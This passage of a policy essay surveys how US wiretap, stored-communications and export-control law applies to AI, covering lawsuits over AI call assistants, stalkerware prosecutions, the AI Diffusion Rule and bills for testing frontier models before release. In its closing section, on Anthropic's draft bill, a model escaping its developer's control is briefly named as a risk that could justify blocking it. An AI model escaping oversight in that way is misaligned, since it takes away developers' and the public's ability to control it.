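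Congress has not taken up that proposal. For the Act's fortieth anniversary in 2026, Lawfare published six papers that mostly propose repairing it instead. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) would also require a warrant for all stored content. It would let defendants suppress content that the government obtained unlawfully and add a category, "processing services", designed for modern computing. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) would raise the pen register standard to the one for stored records, which requires specific facts. It would also extend the Wiretap Act's suppression rule and its full list of limits to email.

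The other four papers, which Brookings summarises, cover secrecy orders, location data, foreign governments' requests and "reverse" searches, in which police ask a company who was at a place or typed a phrase. Pell and Salgado, who also wrote the Brookings article, think the Act needs "selective updates" rather than replacement. Their account shows that even these are hard to pass. The drafters expected the law to last one decade, perhaps two, and members have introduced reform bills in every Congress for the past fifteen years.

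Part of this disagreement is about how to write statutes. Cooper wants technology-neutral rules, which describe conduct in general terms so that the law still applies when equipment changes. Paul Ohm, another law professor, argued against such rules in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He worried that a neutral rule extends to technologies Congress has never considered, without anyone having to ask whether the old balance between police and privacy still makes sense. He argued that a rule about a named technology becomes obsolete, which forces legislators to look at the replacement. The 2001 pen register amendment supports Ohm, since its neutral wording extended a standard for dialled numbers to data that reveals much more. The 180-day rule supports Cooper, since it became obsolete decades ago and Congress has not been forced to act. In his 2026 paper on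 reverse searches, Ohm proposes banning them by default and then authorising particular types, starting with geofence warrants under strict rules that borrow from the Wiretap Act.

### Is the AI vendor eavesdropping?

Most lawsuits that apply wiretap law to AI rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, whereas federal law accepts the consent of one party. Section 631 punishes anyone who taps a telephone wire, reads the contents of a communication "in transit" without permission, uses information obtained in these ways, or helps someone else do any of this. Section 632 punishes recording a confidential conversation. Victims can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater, and do not have to prove any loss.

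Section 631 does not stop a company from analysing its own calls, because a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. But most companies buy the software for this from a vendor, whose computers process the call as it happens. Courts must then decide whether the vendor is a third party listening in or just the company's tool. Google sells software that gives call centre staff live transcripts and suggested replies, and it called this product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

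Some courts accept that comparison unless the vendor uses the conversations for its own purposes, a rule known as the extension test. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in San Francisco treated a firm that recorded visits to a website as an extension of the site's owner. Other courts apply the capability test and reject the comparison if the vendor merely could use the conversations that way. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned Verizon, Home Depot and other companies said that nobody had told them about Google's software. Judge Rita Lin adopted the capability test in February 2025 and let the case proceed. Simpson explains the reasoning in *Dressing old laws in class-action suits*. The clause of section 631 about using intercepted information requires use or attempted use, but the clauses about tapping and reading do not. Requiring proof of use under those clauses would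 add a condition that the legislators left out.

The capability test also helps callers, who cannot find out what a vendor does with their recordings. The objection is that almost any company that runs software on its own servers could in theory use its clients' data, so a vendor may count as an eavesdropper because it could do something its contract forbids. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) reports that Google argued it could not use the calls without its clients' permission and had not done so. Judge Lin found that Google's ability to use them was enough at that stage.

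| Case | Tool | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* (California, February 2025) | Live transcripts and suggested replies for call centres | Proceeds; Google could use the calls for its own purposes |
| *Gutierrez v. Converse* (Ninth Circuit, July 2025) | Website chat run by Salesforce | Fails; no evidence that Salesforce read the messages |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (California, August 2025) | AI that takes phone orders for Domino's | Proceeds; the vendor allegedly learns from the calls |
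| *Valencia v. Invoca* (California, November 2025) | Call transcripts and detection of callers' moods | Proceeds; the vendor could use the data and allegedly does |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (Illinois, January 2026) | Transcripts and summaries of calls to dental clinics | Federal claim dismissed; the AI was part of the phone provider's ordinary business |
| *In re Otter.AI* (California, August 2026) | Note-taker that joins online meetings | Proceeds; Otter allegedly trains its models on the conversations |

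Most of these rulings only decide whether a case may continue, so the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In the Ninth Circuit case *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), the plaintiff had to produce evidence. Nora Gutierrez had used the chat window on Converse's website, and she offered proof that Salesforce encrypted the messages and a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from its accounts. The judges said that at best this showed that Salesforce "could read" the messages, while section 631 requires that somebody read them or try to. The decision does not strictly reject the capability test, which decides whether a vendor is a third party, but it means that a plaintiff who passes that test can still lose. It is also unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

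The complaint against Otter alleged that the company actually used the recordings, so the claim did not depend on the capability test. Judge Eumi Lee found it plausible that Otter used them to develop its own models, and on that basis Otter could count as an eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). A July 2026 suit against Granola, another note-taking company, concerns software that records directly from a user's computer and so never appears in the list of participants. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, expects the Otter ruling to guide courts in similar suits over ChatGPT and Grok.

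### The federal Wiretap Act gives different answers

The federal claim against Otter also survived, although the account holder who invited the note-taker had presumably consented. Under federal law, one party's consent is not enough if somebody intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Justin Brewer, who joined a Zoom meeting without knowing Otter was recording it, argued that training AI on private conversations is such a tort. If courts ultimately accept that argument, one person's consent may no longer protect an AI vendor that keeps the recordings for its own use.

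*Lisota* had the opposite outcome. A dental patient sued over RingCentral's phone service, which transcribed and summarised calls and assessed the caller's mood. The Wiretap Act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of their business, an exception that in 1968 protected phone companies. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the judge found AI analysis essential to RingCentral's service because the company described itself as an AI-powered communications platform. So the more a phone provider advertises its AI, the safer it may be under federal law. In California, such advertising can hurt a vendor. The judge in the Domino's case relied partly on ConverseNow's own promotion of its "self-learning system", quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI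 Customer Service Provider* (2025).

Courts also disagree about whether a secret recording is harmful enough for a federal suit. The *Lisota* judge thought it was, because it resembles the old tort of intruding on someone's private affairs. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over software that recorded how a visitor used a shopping website, because the visitor had suffered no concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article in a Maine law journal, contrasts *Popa* with *Ambriz* and predicts trouble for claims based only on what software could do. But a recorded phone call is more private than a record of mouse clicks, so *Popa* may be a weak precedent for cases about AI call assistants.

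Appeals courts also have not settled whether an AI vendor is a third party. *Ambriz* dates from 2023. In June 2026 the parties were still arguing over the complaint, and Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended version, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026).

### Judges who want a new law

In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of San Francisco called the language of the California act "a total mess". In the case before him, a treatment centre for eating disorders had put the Meta Pixel on its website, and this code sent Meta data about what visitors did there. Chhabria ruled for the centre because the evidence showed that Meta had not read the data while it was "in transit". He applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts in favour of the defendant, because the act is a criminal statute, according to Duane Morris'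 *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA "In Transit" Liability* (2025). He urged the legislature to start over, saying "it would probably be best to erase the board entirely".

Judge Jay Bybee had made a similar point in *Gutierrez*. Section 631's clause on tapping refers to a "telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument", and Bybee thought that an online chat sent from an iPhone involves none of these. California had amended the act for cellular and cordless phones in 1985, 1990 and 1992, so its legislators knew how to update it. Bybee suspected that plaintiffs preferred the old act because it offers $5,000 per violation, compared with $750 under the state's 2018 consumer privacy law, which was written for the internet.

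Judge Lin reasoned in *Ambriz* that protecting only landline calls would defeat the act's purpose now that most people use smartphones, according to MLex's *Google fails to dismiss amended claims in US wiretap case* (2025). Lin was considering a phone call and Bybee a typed chat, so both could be right. But Lin looked to what the legislators wanted to protect, while Bybee looked to what they would have recognised as a telephone. California's highest court has leaned towards Lin's approach, telling judges to favour the reading that better protects privacy.

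### Pen registers on web pages

The pen register provision produced stranger results. In 2015, California copied the federal statute to give police and judges rules for pen register orders, and put the copy inside the 1967 act, which lets anyone injured by any violation sue for $5,000. The federal pen register statute contains no such right. Legislators gave "little, if any, thought" to the combination or to websites, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026).

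When someone opens a web page, the site receives their IP address, the number it uses to send the page back. Many sites also load advertising software that passes the address to other companies. Plaintiffs argued that this software is a "process" that records "addressing" information without a court order. A federal judge in San Diego accepted a version of the argument in *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), which concerned a broker that collected people's locations through code in other companies' apps. Most federal judges in California followed. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), about a gaming site, the judge acknowledged the company's fear that the ruling could disrupt how the internet works, but said narrowing the law was up to the legislature.

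State trial judges mostly dismissed these suits. One said the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". Another concluded from the 2015 law's history that it covered only telephones. No California appeals court had published a decision on the question by July 2026. A Ninth Circuit case about IP addresses, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drummer v. CoStar Group, Inc* (2026), was pending in June 2026.

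A business alliance counted about 600 suits against California businesses under the 1967 act in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. One Los Angeles lawyer made claims against some forty plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento for a single client, another lawyer who had never been a customer of theirs.

State senator Anna Caballero's SB 690 would originally have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the whole 1967 act, and the state senate passed it 35 to 0. Privacy and immigrant groups objected that companies could then secretly record conversations and sell what they learned. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was too blunt, and Caballero narrowed the bill to the pen register provision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. The law abolishes private pen register suits over websites and apps and applies retroactively to cases filed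 since January 2025, according to Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*. The conduct is still illegal and the attorney general can still prosecute it, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, reports that the law also shields large technology companies, although small businesses were the public face of the campaign.

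SB 690 does little for AI vendors, because the suits over call assistants and note-takers rely on sections 631 and 632, which it does not change. Vendors may even face more of these suits. Pan and colleagues say that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act.

### Stored AI chats

The Stored Communications Act may fit chatbots fairly well despite its age. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn argues that a user's prompts and a chatbot's replies are the contents of electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a company's server that way for over twenty years, and have counted search queries as contents. Pfefferkorn also thinks that AI companies fall into at least one of the Act's two categories of provider, and that police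 therefore need a warrant for the chats.

The government appears to agree. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Act in applying for a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent in Maine may have reused a form written for email, and the application did not make clear which category OpenAI belonged to.

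That matters if the government ever relies on the Act's literal text, which lets it obtain a customer's data from a remote computing service with less than a warrant. Until a court rules, users rely partly on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for users' content, while xAI asks for a "subpoena, court order, or warrant" as appropriate. Pell and Salgado's single warrant rule would remove the doubt. None of this helps users whose chats a company analyses for its own purposes, because the Act mainly restricts disclosure to others.

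### Words that stretched and words that did not

The term "contents" has worked best. The Ninth Circuit gives it the same meaning in section 631 as in the federal Wiretap Act. Judges have applied it to search terms, and to a hospital web address that contained the word "colitis", since either can reveal what a person was asking about. They have generally not counted a user's location and contact details as contents. Because the term describes what the law protects and isn't tied to a particular machine, a judge can apply it to a prompt fairly easily.

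The phrase "in transit" has caused more trouble. It suited wires that could be tapped only during a call, but AI software can analyse a recording just as well an hour later. A vendor that waited until the caller hung up would have a better defence under section 631, though the caller would have lost just as much privacy. References to telephones have become outdated in a similar way. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises companies to check whether their call centres contain any landline or cellular equipment, because after *Guerra v. Papa John's* its absence may defeat a suit over recorded calls. Callers cannot know which equipment the person answering uses.

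"Device or process", by contrast, was so broad that it covered ordinary web pages, and the exceptions were not widened to match. California's pen register law allows recording with the user's consent, but only by providers of communications services, so a bakery with a website arguably cannot rely on that exception even if every visitor consents.

Section 631 exempts phone companies, which was an obstacle for the customers in *Ambriz* who had called Verizon. Their lawyers turned to a section that forbids cable and satellite television companies to monitor conversations in a subscriber's home. Judge Lin let that claim against Google proceed because Verizon also counted as a television provider and the plaintiff had phoned from home. The section presumably would not have covered the same call made from a car.

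## The case for licensing or banning the capability itself

The people who sued Google and Otter could go to court only after the software had processed their conversations. Requiring a judge's approval moves the check earlier but restrains only people who ask for approval, and a stalker or a foreign intelligence service won't. Supporters of licences and bans would therefore control who may make, sell or receive the tool. They argue that once many people have a dangerous tool, policing each use comes too late.

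The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes an ambitious version of this idea, in which the government would license the chips companies need to build the most capable models, the building of those models, and their release. A full system would almost certainly need a new statute, according to the memo, which also covers parts that officials could build with existing powers. It lists export control among the most promising of those powers.

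### The ban on eavesdropping equipment

The Wiretap Act's device ban, Section 2512, is the closest thing in surveillance law to a ban on a capability. Its "primarily useful" test is based on a device's design (govinfo, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting*).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists devices the Senate meant to ban in 1968, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, fountain pens and cigarette packs. The Senate report exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although someone could point one at a private conversation across a park. Most buyers of a sports microphone want to record a game, whereas a microphone inside a fountain pen has hardly any use except to record people secretly. A later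 Senate report extended the ban to kits of parts that a buyer could readily assemble into such a device.

A separate clause forbids advertising any device in a way that promotes secret interception, whatever else the device can do. Under *United States v. Bast* (1974), that clause applies even if the advertisement promotes recordings that federal law allows because one party consents. So a shop can lawfully sell a small recorder, and a customer can lawfully use it to secretly record a business partner, but the shop can't advertise it for that purpose.

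Software makes the design test harder to apply. An app that copies a phone's messages to another person works much the same way whether a parent has openly installed it on a child's phone or a husband has hidden it on his wife's. The main differences are whether the app conceals itself and how the company sells it.

Prosecutors have rarely used the ban against phone-spying software, often called stalkerware. In 2014 the maker of StealthGenie pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine, according to CyberScoop. The next conviction came in January 2026, when Bryan Fleming, who ran a Michigan company called pcTattletale, pleaded guilty. He had marketed its software as a way to catch cheating partners, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. Federal agents began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware sites in June 2021. They concentrated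 on Fleming because he worked from inside the United States, according to SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case*. In April 2026 a San Diego judge fined him $5,000 and imposed no prison time beyond the one day he had already served, according to The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*.

Because both makers pleaded guilty, neither case shows how a jury would apply "primarily useful" to an app with some innocent uses. Fleming's advertising made his case unusually easy, and a company that sold the same program as a parental control tool would be much harder to convict.

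### Bans on AI image and voice tools

Some newer laws apply a similar test to AI. Sections 72 to 74 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalise making, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers websites as well as files. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as under the American device ban.

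The British test, which depends on what somebody built a tool to do, suits AI better than the American one, which depends on what the tool's design is mainly good for. Developers of a general image model didn't make it for child abuse images, even if it can produce them, so the model is probably legal. Someone who trains a copy of it further on abuse images has adapted it, and that copy is illegal. Anyone who supplies the copy is also guilty, unless they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Police, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have defences for their own work. However, the test probably does little about a company that releases a general model without safeguards, no matter how many people misuse it.

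The same Act bans "nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act would take effect on June 29, 2026. But in August the government's official text still marked the offence for child abuse image generators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, so the June date doesn't settle whether the nudification ban applies.

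Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from voice cloning. The law, in force since July 2024, lets people sue anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice or likeness without permission. A site that offers a menu of famous singers' voices would fit that description, but a general text-to-speech program probably wouldn't. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, by contrast, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, but doesn't ban the software that produces the fakes.

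### When encryption was a munition

The US government has used export licensing to control software before. For much of the 1990s, the State Department kept most encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key gives an eavesdropper more possibilities to try. The department generally let companies export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than about 40 bits, so that American intelligence agencies could still read foreigners' messages.

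Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a message protected by the weak version in eight days.

The controls also failed to keep strong encryption in the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same programs. In 1997 PGP's supporters took advantage of this by shipping its code to Europe as printed books, which volunteers scanned back into a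 working program.

President Bill Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Companies could then export products with somewhat longer keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Few people wanted that feature. By 1999 companies in more than thirty other countries were making encryption products, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption too. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any key length to most foreign customers after a one-time review, and lifted most restrictions on published source code.

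### Bernstein and code as speech

The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the government can't require a licence to speak. The government replied that it was regulating what the code does when a computer runs it, whatever ideas it may convey to a reader.

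Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit did too. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so licensing its publication was a "prior restraint", the legal term for a rule that requires official permission to publish. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for their decisions, and that no court reviewed those decisions. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a binding ruling.

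In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could still justify the export controls. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* says the Bernstein cases revealed that source code is subject to the First Amendment, which is too strong because the appeals court opinion in Bernstein was withdrawn.

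The argument may be weaker for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because no one reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them. The 2018 export statute also still exempts licensing decisions from ordinary court review, one of the features the 1999 panel disliked. No court had to decide the question in 2025, because the first licensing rule for model weights exempted published weights.

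### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added an entry for model weights (4E091) to the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by warning that better models would help malicious people develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

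The entry covered closed weights, which a developer keeps private, if training the model had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials chose this measure as a reasonable proxy for model performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights to any country. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If somebody had published a better open-weight model, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

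Under the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a specific, closely reviewed interface. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities equipped with controlled American chips.

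The rule's security guidelines did not forbid foreign data centres to give customers remote access to a model, and they stated that nothing in them prevented a developer from intentionally publishing its weights. So a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese military. This looks absurd as a security measure, but it follows from the general exemption for published software. Requiring a licence for publication would have raised Bernstein's argument again.

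*Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, generally supported the framework. It urged the department to account for progress in algorithms, which lets developers build a better model with the same amount of computing, and suggested changing how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

Companies never had to comply with the entry. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce them. This did not rescind the rule, though many people describe it that way. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It pointed out that the department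 wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release, but "initiated" one in the PDF. It also found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

By then the department had already sent the White House a rule to replace parts of the framework, on February 26, 2026, and withdrawn it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights, but kept a few provisions about chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That entry had been in the regulations for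 22 months and never restrained anybody.

### Few suppliers and a clear checkpoint

Supporters of licensing can fairly say that the encryption controls were a bad test of their idea. A single programmer could write strong encryption, the mathematics was public, and the program fitted on a floppy disk. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and they already guard the weights closely because they sell access to them. The government therefore has few firms to watch and a definite event to license, which is the transfer of a copy of the weights outside the developer, after which nobody can recall it.

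Speed is their other strong argument. The Commerce Department created 4E091 without new legislation, and it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a single letter. It lifted the restrictions by July 1, after the company had strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). But an agency can drop a control as quickly as it creates one. A new administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule with just a press release, whereas the Wiretap Act's device ban has lasted since 1968 because only Congress can repeal it.

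Licensing or banning a capability depends on being able to tell dangerous tools from similar harmless ones. That was easy with the bugged martini olive, and it is fairly easy with some AI software. The Institute for Law & AI's memo describes a Commerce Control List entry for programs specially designed to train neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images automatically. An exporter can tell whether a program fits that description.

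Officials could measure the length of an encryption key precisely, but key length didn't separate good uses from bad ones, because banks and spies need equally strong encryption. Training compute has the same weakness, because a model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company trying to fix them. Compute is also a less reliable measure of strength than key length, since algorithms keep improving.

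The November 2026 rule focuses on chips, which officials can count and inspect, but the Commerce Department still had to distinguish between their uses. It now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it saw no comparable threat in them. The exempt systems run on the same hardware, so a data centre with Chinese customers has to find out what those customers are using the chips for.

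## The case for a new statute written for AI

Some people want to stop adapting old statutes because of problems such as telling harmless recommender systems from military projects that run on the same chips. In their view, each of those laws depends on something that AI lacks. A wiretap order depends on an investigation with a suspect or a phone line, the device ban on equipment with one main purpose, and an export licence on an item that passes from a seller to a buyer. Millions of people can use the same general-purpose model for unrelated ends, and the company that released it can change how it behaves overnight.

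Most supporters of a new statute would still borrow parts of the old laws, such as the neutral judge and the order that expires. They would add a competent body to test the technology and a legal power designed for acting on the results. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, treats the lack of each as a separate problem. Officials who have no legal power over AI use emergency tools that don't fit, as they did with the export order of June 2026. If they have the power but no evaluator, they impose restrictions that nobody has checked against the evidence. Wiretap judges manage without technical staff because they routinely decide whether a suspect is probably dealing drugs, but few could judge whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

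### Testing before release

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to create a review agency. Its technical core would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with the main developers. The agency would have 30 days before release to review each frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Rasser expects little extra delay, because companies already spend the weeks before a release looking for flaws.

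If someone reported an acute threat from a model, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. Rasser thinks this is feasible because the agency would test one specific claim against results it already had. The agency could then issue a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days.

Remedies would depend on the severity of the problem. A company whose model had a narrow "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards, might only have to patch and monitor it. If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the company might have to limit access and keep fuller logs. It would face temporary restrictions if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, restrictions would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines,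 and courts would review the result.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to put their most powerful systems through an Energy Department testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, and it would leave the department to propose a permanent system to Congress within about a year. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Diffusion Rule uses the same threshold, which will likewise become outdated as algorithms improve. Congress has not enacted the bill.

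OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would also make testing compulsory once CAISI had the capacity. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this rule removes the check just when the evaluator is overloaded, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. OpenAI would rely on public disclosure and on liability for severe harms, but Khan objects that neither can undo a catastrophe.

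Rasser's proposal has a milder form of the same problem, because its restrictions would lapse if the agency were overworked. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year.

Definitions are a problem for a new statute too. OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan also warns that Congress could easily override the state AI laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop.

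Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft's override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities was a reason to support the bill.

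The draft would license private verifiers to test the models. CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The verifiers would monitor developers continuously and report at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop this scheme, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough to call one safe, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and people to find out. Khan's objection to the private assessors in OpenAI's blueprint applies here too. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, and no assessor would depend on fees from the company it was assessing.

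On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October the FRONTIER Act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress.

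### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for AI testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. The company wanted state AI rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, dismaying safety advocates who had expected it to resemble the June proposal.

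Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to petition a federal court.

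The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Stanciuc, the company under assessment could pay its evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on their conclusions, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

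This somewhat resembles a wiretap application, since the government must convince a judge before it can act, but the showing is much harder to make. A wiretap applicant needs probable cause of a listed crime, which can be as ordinary as mail fraud, and in an emergency officers can start without an order if a single person is in immediate danger of death. The applicant also appears alone, because telling the suspect would defeat the purpose, whereas an AI developer would presumably fight the case. Police gather their own evidence, but Commerce would have to prove a forecast about a model when most of the evidence is inside the company that built it.

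Part of the gap is reasonable, because a wiretap affects only the people who use one line, while blocking a model cuts off every customer, as the June order did for 18 days.

The two schemes also differ in who must persuade the judge. Under wiretap law, it is the person who wants to use the intrusive tool, and nobody listens without the judge's approval, so delay and doubt protect the person at risk. Under the draft, it is the official who wants to block a model, and the model stays on sale unless the official succeeds, so delay and doubt protect the developer. The draft therefore leaves the decision to a judge, as wiretap law does, but without the caution built into the wiretap order.

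Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed a related imbalance in the draft, which would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators, who could certify themselves, would compete to sell the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

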